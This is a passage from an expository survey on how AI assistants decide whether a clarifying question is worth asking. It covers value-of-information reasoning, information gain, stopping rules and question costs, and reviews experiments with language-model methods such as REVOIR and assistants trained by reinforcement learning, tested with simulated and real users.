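Many systems choose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty from an answer. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of 0. In the university town, the assistant's uncertainty about whether the user prefers cheap or fast trains is 0.88 bits, and a truthful answer would remove all of it. Suppose the assistant could also ask whether the user prefers window or aisle seats, and that travellers are evenly split. That answer would remove 1 bit. An assistant that maximises information gain will therefore ask about seats, even if the railway doesn't take seat reservations, so the answer can't affect the booking.

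Information gain also doesn't depend on the stakes. If every utility in the train example were a hundred times larger, the question about cheap and fast trains would be worth 240 instead of 2.4, but its information gain would still be 0.88 bits. In the table of values, the question is worth most at 57%, where the two bookings are equally good, while entropy is highest at 50%.

Information gain is popular partly because it is easier to compute. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, but point out that often only a small part of what a system could learn about a user affects what it recommends. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* makes the same criticism of recent methods for language models.

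*CLAIM* (2026) describes a current system that still uses information gain but avoids part of the problem. Several language models answer the user's request, and the system groups their answers by meaning and measures the entropy across the groups. It then simulates the user's reply to each candidate question, has the models answer again, and picks the question that reduces the entropy most. Because the system measures uncertainty about the final answer rather than about the user, a question that would leave the answer unchanged should score close to zero. But it still treats all differences between answers as equally important, so an even split between two equally good hotels has the same entropy as an even split between a safe and a dangerous dose of a medicine.

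Sometimes a question is asked before there is any decision that the answer could improve. A biographer interviewing someone, or an assistant getting to know a new user, may want to learn things whose use will only become clear later. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) points out that the value-of-information rule does not directly cover these cases. An assistant could still apply the rule by guessing which decisions are likely to come up. If it has little idea what they will be, it may be reasonable to choose questions by information gain instead.

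### A few questions about prenatal testing

Chajewska and colleagues applied the rule to a decision where mistakes are serious and a full interview would be exhausting. A pregnant woman has to decide whether to have a test for chromosomal abnormalities, which of two tests to have, and what to do after each possible result. The more accurate test can be done earlier but carries a higher risk of miscarriage. The researchers built their population prior from the utilities of 51 pregnant women, which an earlier study had recorded. For each new woman, their program repeats these steps:

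1. It finds the strategy with the highest expected utility under its current beliefs about her.
2. It estimates the expected loss from stopping now. To do this, it draws many possible utility functions from its beliefs, finds the best strategy for each, and averages how much worse the current strategy would be.
3. If the expected loss is below a chosen threshold, it recommends the current strategy and stops.
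4. Otherwise, it asks the question with the highest value of information, updates its beliefs and starts again.

Each question is a hypothetical choice between getting some outcome for sure and taking a gamble on the best one. If the gamble has a 60% chance of the best outcome, her answer shows only whether the sure outcome's utility is above or below 0.6. The program does not go on to find the exact odds at which she is indifferent. It can move to a different outcome, because it needs her utilities only precisely enough to choose a strategy.

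Chajewska and colleagues also prove that, when the utilities of different outcomes are statistically independent, the most valuable odds to ask about are always at a point where two strategies are equally good. The same logic applies to the trip to the coast, where the direct train costs £26 more and saves ninety minutes. The assistant should ask whether the user would pay £26 to save that time. If it asks about £10 and the user says yes, it still won't know which train to book.

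To test the program, Chajewska and colleagues estimated the prior from four-fifths of the women and answered its questions with the recorded utilities of the rest. They tried two stopping thresholds. The ranges below cover mothers of different ages, and losses are on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

| Stopping threshold | Average number of questions | Most questions | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
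| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 16 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9–9.0 | 16 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

So two to four questions were usually enough, despite the large number of possible outcomes. The questions also tended to be easy, because the odds in the gamble were on average 0.21 away from the point of indifference, where answers are least reliable.

Some results were much worse than the averages, however. With the looser threshold, at least one woman would have received a recommendation that lost her 0.28 in utility, more than a quarter of the distance between the worst outcome and the best. The program usually overestimated its losses, which made it less likely to stop too early, but its prior came from only about forty women, and a new user's views may not resemble any of theirs. The test also assumed that women's answers would match their recorded utilities. Real answers would be less consistent,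 so the program would probably need more of them.

### When to stop asking

If each question has a known cost, the assistant should stop asking when no remaining question is worth more than it costs. Chajewska and colleagues did not give questions a cost, so their loss threshold has to take the place of one. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that the expected loss equals the value of perfect information, which is what the assistant would gain from learning everything relevant at once. In the university town, this is 2.4 points. No question or series of questions can be worth more than that, so if every question costs at least 3 points, the assistant can act without considering what to ask.

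Asking won't always help, though, even when the expected loss is large. If the user doesn't yet know whether they will be in a hurry on Saturday, the expected loss is still 2.4, but no question today can reduce it. An assistant that asked whenever the expected loss exceeded a threshold would keep asking.

Another common rule is to stop asking once the assistant is, say, 90% sure of what the user wants. Like information gain, this rule ignores the stakes. An assistant that is 95% sure will stop whether resolving the remaining doubt is worth 0.4 points or, with stakes a hundred times higher, 40. In tests by Dong and colleagues, confidence thresholds could work well, but the best threshold changed with the task and the assumed penalty for asking, so someone had to tune it each time.

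All these rules need a prior or some other source of probabilities. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) proposes an alternative for when there is none. Regret is how much less utility the user gets from the assistant's action than from the best action for that user. For each action, the assistant finds the largest regret possible under any utility function that fits the user's answers so far, then picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. It can keep asking questions until that regret is acceptable.

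In the train example, booking the cheap train could cause a regret of 10 − 2 = 8, and booking the fast one a regret of 10 − 4 = 6. The assistant would therefore book the fast train, even though 70% of travellers prefer the cheap one. The rule protects the user against the worst mistake, but it doesn't use what the assistant learned in training about how common each preference is. It makes most sense when the assistant has no good data on similar people, or when its designers care more about avoiding a serious mistake than about the average result.

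### When two questions are worth more than their sum

The test so far is myopic, meaning that it values each question as if the assistant had to act right after getting the answer. This can make an assistant stop asking questions too early.

Suppose a user wants something to do on the coast. The assistant can book either a museum visit, worth 5 to anyone, or a fishing trip, worth 10 if the user both enjoys small boats and is willing to leave at five in the morning, and 0 otherwise. Each condition holds with probability one half, independently of the other. The fishing trip therefore has an expected utility of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so the museum is the assistant's best choice without more information.

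If the assistant asks only about boats and the user says no, it books the museum. If the user says yes, the fishing trip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as the museum. Asking only about boats therefore adds nothing, and neither does asking only about the early start. But if the assistant learns both facts, there is a 25% chance that it can book the fishing trip and achieve a utility of 10. The expected utility rises to 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25, so together the questions add 1.25.

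A myopic assistant asks neither question, however little each costs. An assistant that plans ahead asks about boats first, and asks about the early start only if the user says yes. It asks 1.5 questions on average, so the plan is worthwhile if each question costs less than 1.25 / 1.5, or about 0.83.

Boutilier made this objection to the method of Chajewska and colleagues and treated the whole conversation as a single planning problem, a POMDP. The hidden state is the user's utility function. At each step the system can ask a question, which costs something and changes only its beliefs, or it can make a decision, which ends the process. The value of having beliefs *b* is

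V(b) = max { maxₐ EU(a, b), max over q of [ −c(q) + γ Σᵣ P(r | q, b) V(bᵣ) ] }.

Here EU(a, b) is the expected utility of action *a* under beliefs *b*, bᵣ stands for the beliefs after answer *r*, and γ is the discount factor. The first term is the value of acting now, and the second is the value of asking the best question. V(bᵣ) includes the option of asking again. A myopic rule replaces V(bᵣ) with maxₐ EU(a, bᵣ), the value of acting immediately after the answer.

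Boutilier illustrates the difference with seven outcomes and seven decisions. Six of the outcomes form a ring. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, with a utility of about 0.95 each, and the other four have a utility of about 0.05 each. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one the user likes. Six of the decisions each give an even chance of either outcome in a particular pair. The seventh is a safe choice with a utility of about 0.75.

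Suppose the system asks about one outcome and learns that the user likes it. Two pairs are still possible. Guessing between them gives an expected utility of about 0.73, still less than the safe choice, so under the myopic rule the system asks nothing. But if the answers are accurate, two or three questions are enough to identify the pair and raise the expected utility to about 0.95. This is clearly worthwhile at the cost of 0.02 per question that Boutilier assumes.

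Questions often have diminishing returns, with each answer adding less than the one before. Krause and Guestrin explain in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) that when a measure of usefulness has diminishing returns, picking the best next observation each time achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. They prove that the value of information doesn't always have diminishing returns, because it may take several observations to justify a change of action. In the coastal example, the first answer is worth nothing, but after a "yes" the second is worth 2.5.

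Planning further ahead quickly requires much more computation. With 20 yes-or-no questions to choose from, there are 40 possible combinations of a first question and its answer, about 55,000 sequences of three questions and answers, and about 700 trillion of ten. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, report that designers of expert systems relied on the myopic rule for this reason. They propose a shortcut that uses the statistical properties of large samples to estimate what many tests would reveal together. A simpler remedy is to judge small groups of questions as well as single ones, which would solve the fishing example.

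Boutilier did most of the computation in advance. This took more than three hours for a problem with four outcomes, after which the system could choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. But his approximation was crude, and the system often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions. In the example with seven outcomes, it sometimes kept asking when it already had enough information to decide. His results, which he calls preliminary, show that an assistant can ask too many questions if it poorly estimates the value of later ones, whereas ignoring that value can lead it to ask too few.

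More recent experiments suggest that the myopic rule does well in ordinary recommendation. Martin, Boutilier and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, simulated users of film and music recommenders who answered up to ten questions such as "Do you like science fiction?" They compared a search that examines every question with one that samples promising sequences of questions. The exhaustive search produced better recommendations, even though on the two larger datasets it could look only one question ahead. The myopic rule probably suits film recommendation because one answer about a genre often changes what to recommend. The rule is more likely to fail when there is a good safe option and the better one depends on several conditions at once, as with a medical treatment or a complicated trip.

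### What a question costs

The formula requires c(q) to be in the same units as the utility of the result. The user's time is fairly easy to convert. Suppose a price-minded traveller would pay £8 to save ninety minutes. If the assistant spends £26 to save that time, the traveller loses £18. In the train example this mistake costs 6 points, so a point is worth £3. The question about cheap and fast trains is then worth £7.20 when the assistant is 70% sure, and £1.20 when it is 95% sure. If the question takes ten seconds to answer and the user values their time at £12 an hour, it costs about 3p.

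By this calculation, the assistant should ask unless it is more than about 99.8% sure. Few people would tolerate an assistant that asked so often. If they are right to object, most of the burden of a question must come from something other than the seconds spent answering it.

Part of the cost of a question is delay. If the user is in a meeting for two hours and there is a 10% chance that the fare will rise by £15 in the meantime, waiting for an answer costs £1.50 on average. That is enough to rule out the question if the assistant is 95% sure what the user wants, but not if it is only 70% sure. An assistant can estimate such costs from data on fares and on how quickly the user tends to reply.

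The effort and annoyance a question causes are much harder to measure. The same question is more of a burden when the user is driving than when they are already typing to the assistant. Chajewska and colleagues note that a second question about the same outcome is easier to answer right away than later, and that questions are harder to answer when the user is nearly indifferent between the options. That difficulty matters less than it seems, because a nearly indifferent user loses little if the assistant chooses wrongly. Dong and colleagues add that a question may ask for sensitive information, such as medical symptoms. The time it takes to answer doesn't measure that loss of privacy.

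Researchers usually choose a number for the cost of a question. Boutilier used 0.01, 0.02 and 0.08 in different examples, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. Dong and colleagues tried costs from 0.01 to 0.20 per question. They describe modelling mental effort as a major open problem and treat their fixed cost as a first approximation. The number chosen has a large effect on which strategy is best. Among the simpler strategies in one of their guessing games, the best at a cost of 0.01 was to keep asking until the model was 90% confident, while the best at 0.20 was not to ask at all.

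A fixed cost per question also implies that the fifth question annoys the user no more than the first. In the fishing example, suppose each question costs 0.5. Asking about boats and then, half the time, about the early start costs 0.75 on average and adds 1.25. If the second question costs 1.5 because the user is losing patience, the average cost rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25, which cancels the benefit. The assistant should then not ask the first question either. Martin and colleagues instead model impatience by giving their simulated users a 10% chance of ending the session at each question. Those users still receive a recommendation, however, whereas a real user might close the program and book the train elsewhere.

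If an assistant scores every decision from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.1 counts the same for a choice of sandwich as for a choice of mortgage. Using money avoids this problem, with a question valued at the most the user should be willing to pay for the answer. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* contrasts this buying price with the expected increase in utility, and recommends against using the latter where attitudes to risk matter. But using money also distorts comparisons between users, because £1 means more to a student on a tight budget than to a wealthy commuter.

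The assistant could let users set the cost of a question themselves, as *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents* allows. But many users won't know what number to choose, and will learn how much they mind questions only after a few days of being asked them. So the assistant also has to learn this cost for each user, starting from a prior based on other people.

The estimate does not need to be very accurate for any single question. If it is off by 0.1, the assistant will choose wrongly only when the question's value lies between the estimate and the true figure, and the mistake will lose at most 0.1. But consistent errors add up. An assistant that underestimates the annoyance by 0.1 each time and asks fifty marginal questions a day could lose its user up to 5 points daily, more than twice what the question about cheap and fast trains was worth.

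## Can language models judge when a question is worth asking?

To work out what a question is worth, an assistant needs a list of things the user might want, a probability for each, and a utility for every action it could take. A train-booking program can keep all this in a small table, but people can ask a language model for almost anything, so nobody can list every possible want in advance. Some researchers have the model estimate the probabilities and utilities during the conversation. Others train it on simulated conversations until it asks useful questions without explicit calculation. Both approaches have produced better questions. The evidence that models can tell when to stop asking is weaker, and most of it comes from simulated users, which are language models given a hidden goal and told to answer as a person with that goal would.

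### The rule in ordinary language

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues describe REVOIR, a program that has a language model estimate each part of the formula. Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a story with several screen versions. REVOIR takes these steps:

1. The model writes up to five hypotheses about what the user means, each implying a different answer. It rates from 0 to 10 how well each one fits the conversation so far, and the program turns the ratings into probabilities.
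2. The model proposes five questions, such as "Which version do you mean?"
3. For each question and each hypothesis, the model plays a user with that intent and writes a reply. It then rates the hypotheses again in the light of the reply.
4. The model drafts the answer it would give after each imagined reply, and rates that answer against every hypothesis. The average rating, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of asking the question.
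5. The program subtracts the cost to the user of reading and writing. Users set a budget for each message, such as 100 words to read and 50 to write. Messages within the budget are free. Beyond it the cost rises steadily, and at twice the budget it reaches 1, the value of a perfect answer.
6. The program values an immediate answer in the same way. If the best question comes out ahead, the program asks it and starts again with the user's real reply. Otherwise it answers.

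The ratings stand in for the exact probabilities in Bayes' rule. A language model can also assign a probability to the user's words under each hypothesis, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid these probabilities because they often depend on irrelevant things such as typos and text length. Their cost function is also rough. It adds no penalty for a short question, however many the user has already answered, so it leaves out the annoyance of repeated interruptions.

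Most earlier methods assumed that the conversation ends when the assistant answers, but REVOIR can also allow for corrections. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 60% to the 1947 film, 30% to the 1994 remake and 10% to a 1973 television version. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and asking a question and getting a reply subtracts 0.1. Answering "Edmund Gwenn", the star of the 1947 film, has an expected score of 0.6, compared with 0.9 for asking first, so the program asks.

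The result changes if the user can correct a wrong answer, which also subtracts 0.1. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability of the most likely hypothesis, which here gives 40%. Answering at once is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the program no longer asks. The user would have to reply to every question but only has to correct the guesses that are wrong. This reasoning suits a film question, where a mistake does no lasting harm, much better than the purchase of a non-refundable ticket.

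### Ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with a record of its possible meanings. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and knew which meaning was intended. It also scored the final answers from 0 to 1. They compared REVOIR with three other ways of deciding whether to ask:

- ReAct, a common way of prompting in which the model writes a line of reasoning before each step and then asks or answers as it sees fit;
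- an information-gain version of REVOIR, which scores how certain the model has become instead of how good its answer would be;
- an entropy threshold, which keeps the model asking until its uncertainty falls below a level that the researchers tuned beforehand.

These results are for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model tested. REVOIR and the information-gain version had limits of 200 words to read and 100 to write.

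| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Correctness | Questions and corrections, if the user can correct | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Information gain | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR | 4.0 | 0.544 | 3.1 | 0.562 |

A model that saw the reference answer and reworded it scored only 0.619, so there was little room for improvement. When the first answer was final, REVOIR achieved about two-fifths of the possible improvement, but ReAct did almost as well when it asked as many questions. Running ReAct twenty times and taking a vote scored 0.564, but used more than three times the computation of REVOIR's most compute-intensive setting. On this small model, the explicit calculation added little to ordinary prompting.

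It helped more with Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini. With these models, ReAct asked very few questions, and REVOIR gave more correct answers than any version of ReAct. The information-gain and entropy methods were nearly as accurate as REVOIR when the first answer was final, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

The methods differed more when the user could correct mistakes. On the small model, REVOIR cut its questions from 4.0 to 1.7 and relied on 1.3 corrections instead. ReAct asked more questions than it had without corrections, even though it was told that the user would correct mistakes and that it could therefore answer sooner. The information-gain version scored highest, but it interrupted the user more than twice as often as REVOIR. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues chose the best settings for each method, REVOIR came out ahead as long as the penalty for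 each interruption was above 0.002 on the 0-to-1 scale, or above 0.008 when the first answer was final.

More reasoning did not lead to better decisions about asking. Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and developers can set how much effort they put into it. With ReAct prompting, GPT-5.4-mini asked hardly any questions once its effort was set above "low", and its answers improved only a little and unevenly. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues infer that the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to decide whether to ask. More reasoning can't tell a model which film the user had in mind. All these models are smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, which may behave differently.

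Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also handled ambiguity by answering several interpretations at once. Asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, for example, it listed the actors from four versions. When the model used more than minimal reasoning, such answers scored higher than every method that asked questions. The scoring favoured this approach because it did not penalise length. Even so, a short list is often a sensible reply when reading it takes less effort than answering a question. This approach doesn't work when the assistant has to choose a single action, such as booking one train.

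### Making breakfast

The second experiment used ADAPT, a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. The assistant makes breakfast for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. Its score is the share of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could also ask during cooking. In one version, REVOIR's prompt included the full preferences of other users as examples. Every method in the table used Llama-3.1-70B.

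| Method | Questions | Preferences satisfied, users seen before | Preferences satisfied, new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| ReAct | 2 | 36.1% | 36.8% |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 10 | 44.1% | 42.9% |
| Always ask | 22 | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| REVOIR without examples | 2 | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| REVOIR with examples | 2 | 58.8% | 56.0% |
| Told every preference | 0 | 65.5% | 65.5% |

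With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 43% to 44% for a model that other researchers had fine-tuned for this task, while asking about a fifth as many questions. The figure for new users is fairer because, for users seen before, the examples in REVOIR's prompt included the person it was cooking for. The examples work much like a population prior. For new users, they raised the share of preferences satisfied by 6.5 percentage points without adding any questions.

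Much of REVOIR's success came from how it represented users' preferences. In one version, each hypothesis was a complete profile of a user's preferences, while another kept a separate probability for each preference, so its confidence could be high for the milk and low for the drinks. Without examples, complete profiles satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct. Separate probabilities raised this to between 49% and 52%. Both versions used the same rule for deciding when to ask, so the rule alone does not explain the improvement.

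REVOIR may also have stopped asking too soon. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for each question at only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. For new users, REVOIR with examples asked only two questions and fell 0.095 short of the assistant that knew everything, a gap 190 times the penalty for one question. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the two assistants planned and cooked, and results from the assistant that always asked show that more questions don't guarantee a better breakfast. But the gap is also consistent with REVOIR underestimating what it could still learn.

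### Choosing from a fixed list

Dong and colleagues made the problem easier for language models by supplying the possible actions and questions. Each question had a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no. The model output a probability for each possibility, predicted how the user would answer, and then output new probabilities assuming each answer in turn. The program put these numbers into the value-of-information rule, so nobody had to choose a confidence threshold.

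The experiments tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. The model had to guess which of 100 animals the user was thinking of, diagnose one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, pick a flight for someone whose five earlier choices it had seen, or buy a product after the researchers had removed details from the request. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal. With the same penalty per question, the program kept asking about a patient's symptoms for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it.

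The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The comparison was demanding because the alternatives included confidence thresholds and fixed numbers of questions that Dong and colleagues had tuned for each condition. The combined scores below, from the animal and medical games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, show where the method did well and where it failed.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value-of-information score |
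|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The largest gain, 1.36 points, came when the penalty for asking was moderate. At the two highest penalties, the method did worse than asking nothing. An assistant that estimated the value of questions correctly would ask only when the benefit exceeded the penalty, so on average it should do no worse than one that never asks. The score of −0.96 therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much the answers would help.

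Its stated probabilities may be the cause. A well-calibrated model is, for example, right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. Dong and colleagues found that both models were reasonably well calibrated about animals but less so about diseases. The medical game also has higher stakes, so the same error in a probability changes the value of a question by ten times as much.

### When a model scores its own guesses

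REVOIR depends even more on the model's judgement. The same model proposes the hypotheses, writes the questions, simulates the replies and rates the resulting answers, so an error at one stage can go unnoticed at the next. Suppose all five hypotheses about a train journey concern price and speed. A question about step-free access wouldn't change the booking under any of them, so the program gives the question a value of zero, even if the user travels in a wheelchair.

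The ratings can also miss factual errors. When deciding whether to ask, the model rates whether its draft is correct and complete for the supposed intent, but it has no reference answer and can rely only on its existing knowledge. If an error in that knowledge produces a false draft, the same error will probably lead the model to rate the draft as correct.

Both methods are also myopic, so they would ask nothing in the earlier choice between a museum and a fishing trip. Recalculating after every reply doesn't help if the program never asks the first question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name this as a limitation of REVOIR.

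They did test REVOIR when its assumptions about users were wrong. They made one in five simulated replies unhelpful, such as "Just go with your best guess", without building this behaviour into REVOIR's user model. When the first answer was final, REVOIR still gave the most correct answers with both Llama models. ReAct's answers got worse as unhelpful replies became more common. This suggests that REVOIR can cope with inattentive users, but users who give confident, misleading replies are a harder case.

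### Training a model to ask

Training can do some of this work before the conversation starts. In an early example, STaR-GATE (2024), Andukuri and colleagues trained a language model on its own simulated conversations, keeping only those that made a good final response more likely. Two newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many questions and becomes more likely to ask the ones that earn a high reward.

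Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to watch over an agent that handles customer-service requests. The agent uses software tools to look up orders or change bookings. After each use of a tool, the small model can put a question to the user or stay silent. Its reward is

R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] / L.

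Here G is a written statement of what the user really wants, L is its length in tokens (words or fragments of words), x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. P is the probability the model assigns to G. The reward is positive if the question and answer made G easier to predict, and zero if the model stays silent. By the 200th training step the average reward was about 0.15, which means a typical exchange made each token of G about 16% more probable.

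Unlike information gain, this reward is zero for a question about seats if seats are not part of the goal. A useless exchange often gets a negative reward because it makes the goal harder to predict. But the reward for learning a detail still depends only on how much the detail changes the probability of the text, whether a mistake would cost the user £2 or £2,000. Each question is also scored separately, so one that only prepares the way for another gets no reward.

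For training, Deng and colleagues had to make their simulated user less helpful, so that it gave information only when a question was specific and relevant. A user that revealed its goal in reply to any vague question would have taught the model to ask vague questions.

They then tested the small model with five different agents on 115 shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks. It asked 1.2 questions per task and raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. An untrained model almost five times as large asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate, to 23.0%. The small model's gain was largest on the airline tasks, at 5.4 percentage points, although its training had covered only shopping. But with only 50 airline tasks, that is fewer than three extra successes per agent.

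One agent's results show why the gains were small. It succeeded at 15.4% of tasks when requests were vague, 17.8% when the trained model could ask questions, and 18.0% when the agent had the full request from the start. The questions recovered almost all the success lost to vagueness, but the agent failed at more than four-fifths of the tasks even when it knew exactly what the user wanted. Raising the maximum number of questions helped at first, but then success levelled off or fell. Deng and colleagues suggest that long exchanges distract the agent, in which case a question can do harm even if the user doesn't mind answering it.

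Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask for details that they had removed from descriptions of photographs. One language model split each description into details, and another left out up to 15 of them and rewrote the rest as a natural request for an image. The assistant could question a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only the questions asked. It then wrote its own description for an image generator and was rewarded for the share of missing details it included. Because the reward came at the end of the conversation, training could credit an early question for making a later one useful.

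The assistant learned to ask much better questions. When it could ask one question for each missing detail, it recovered 78.2% of the details, compared with 27.7% before training. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 13.6%, compared with 14.8% before, so it had not simply become better at guessing what photographs contain.

The assistant did not learn when to stop asking questions. During training, the number of questions was either fixed or limited by the simulated user's patience, and asking carried no penalty, so the assistant never had to decide whether another question was worthwhile. When Pranav M R and colleagues let it decide, with a limit of two questions per missing detail, it tended to stop early, and the share of details it recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Training with impatient simulated users, who could break off at any time, did not help. The assistant trained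 this way recovered 65.9% of the details from impatient users, compared with 69.1% for the one trained with patient users.

### A test with real people

Pranav M R and colleagues also ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, publishing their plan before they collected the data. In each session, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. The system then generated one image. Each participant did three sessions with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, in random order.

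| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Duration | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final image with one generated from the participant's first request alone. It uses cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1 and measures how closely two images match after a model has turned each into a list of numbers. The trained assistant achieved almost twice the gain with fewer questions and in less time. Its advantage was clear when people answered three to five questions and absent when they answered none or one, so the advantage seems to come from the conversation.

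The improvement in the images is statistically reliable but small, and participants may not have noticed it. Pranav M R and colleagues did not measure how satisfied participants were or how tiring they found the questions. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and drew answers about 17 words longer, so counting only the number of questions overstates the effort it saved.

This is the best evidence so far that training on simulated users can improve the questions an assistant asks real users. But the assistant asked a question at every turn and the participant decided when to stop, so the result does not show that the assistant can judge when a question is worth asking. The participants also had the photograph in front of them throughout. Someone who wants a picture for a birthday card may not have such a definite image in mind, and then won't yet have answers to some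 of the assistant's questions.

Pranav M R and colleagues were surprised that people stopped sooner with the better assistant, since the simulated users' patience did not depend on how useful the questions were. They suggest that people stop when they feel they have said enough, and that future simulated users should lose patience faster when little important remains unsaid.

### What simulated users get wrong

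Other comparisons with real people have found wider differences. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the place of the simulated user in τ-bench, the set of customer-service tasks that Deng and colleagues adapted. They scored 31 language models from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled these people in style, behaviour, success rates and ratings of the agent. People compared with one another scored 92.7. The best model scored 76.0, and GPT-4o-mini, which played the user in REVOIR's test on ambiguous questions, scored 72.1. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and the best of four models trained specifically to imitate people scored 67.2.

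The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave complete information early, showed little real uncertainty and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Asking looks more useful than it is when a user always answers clearly and accurately, but less necessary when the user says everything at the start. The second effect matters less in the tests of REVOIR and of the image assistant, where the researchers controlled what the first request left out.

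In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the user. The agent's success rate on shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. That 8.9-point range is more than twice the average gain of 3.7 points that Deng and colleagues found from asking better questions. Deng and colleagues used the same kind of simulated user with and without their trained model, so this variation does not invalidate their result, but the gain may not hold with a different simulator, let alone with real people.

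Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to try 18 of the tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with a simulated user, and 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Chance may explain some of the first gap, because the researchers picked those tasks after five simulated failures in a row. The agent succeeded in 51% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39% of those by speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated user's results matched the second group's less closely. An assistant that learned when to ask from such a simulator would probably make the most mistakes with the people it already serves worst.

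REVOIR has had only a small check against human judgement. Nine people at a university read finished conversations, imagined asking the original question with a particular meaning in mind, and decided whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, and six of those ten conflicted with the intended meaning.

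This weakens the case for relying on corrections, because people can't correct a mistake they don't notice. Someone who has the 1994 film in mind may accept "Edmund Gwenn". With the numbers in the Santa example, users would have to catch more than five in six of the wrong answers for answering at once to be better than asking.

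## When can the assistant infer the answer instead of asking?

An assistant can ask fewer questions if it can infer what the user wants without taking up their time. It can draw on what similar people wanted and on what this user has already said or done. For example, a travel assistant may know that people who stay in hostels usually take the cheaper train, and it may have seen this user take a slow train last month. Neither fact is enough to be sure which train the user wants this Saturday, but together they may make a question unnecessary.

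### Guessing from what similar people wanted

Preferences tend to go together, so one answer can help an assistant guess several others. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, describe this with a simple model. Suppose an assistant is writing an email and has to settle *n* details, such as whether to open with a greeting, each with two possible settings. One type of user likes long, polite emails, and the other likes short, direct ones. On each detail, a user departs from their type with probability *p*. The assistant knows *p* and how common each type is, but not which type this user belongs to. It asks about *k* details, guesses the rest and gets *B* of them wrong. The user's utility is

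U = n − k − B.

In this formula, a question carries the same penalty as a wrong detail. Getting a detail right by asking about it therefore adds nothing on balance, so a question is worthwhile only if the answer also improves the assistant's guesses about the other details.

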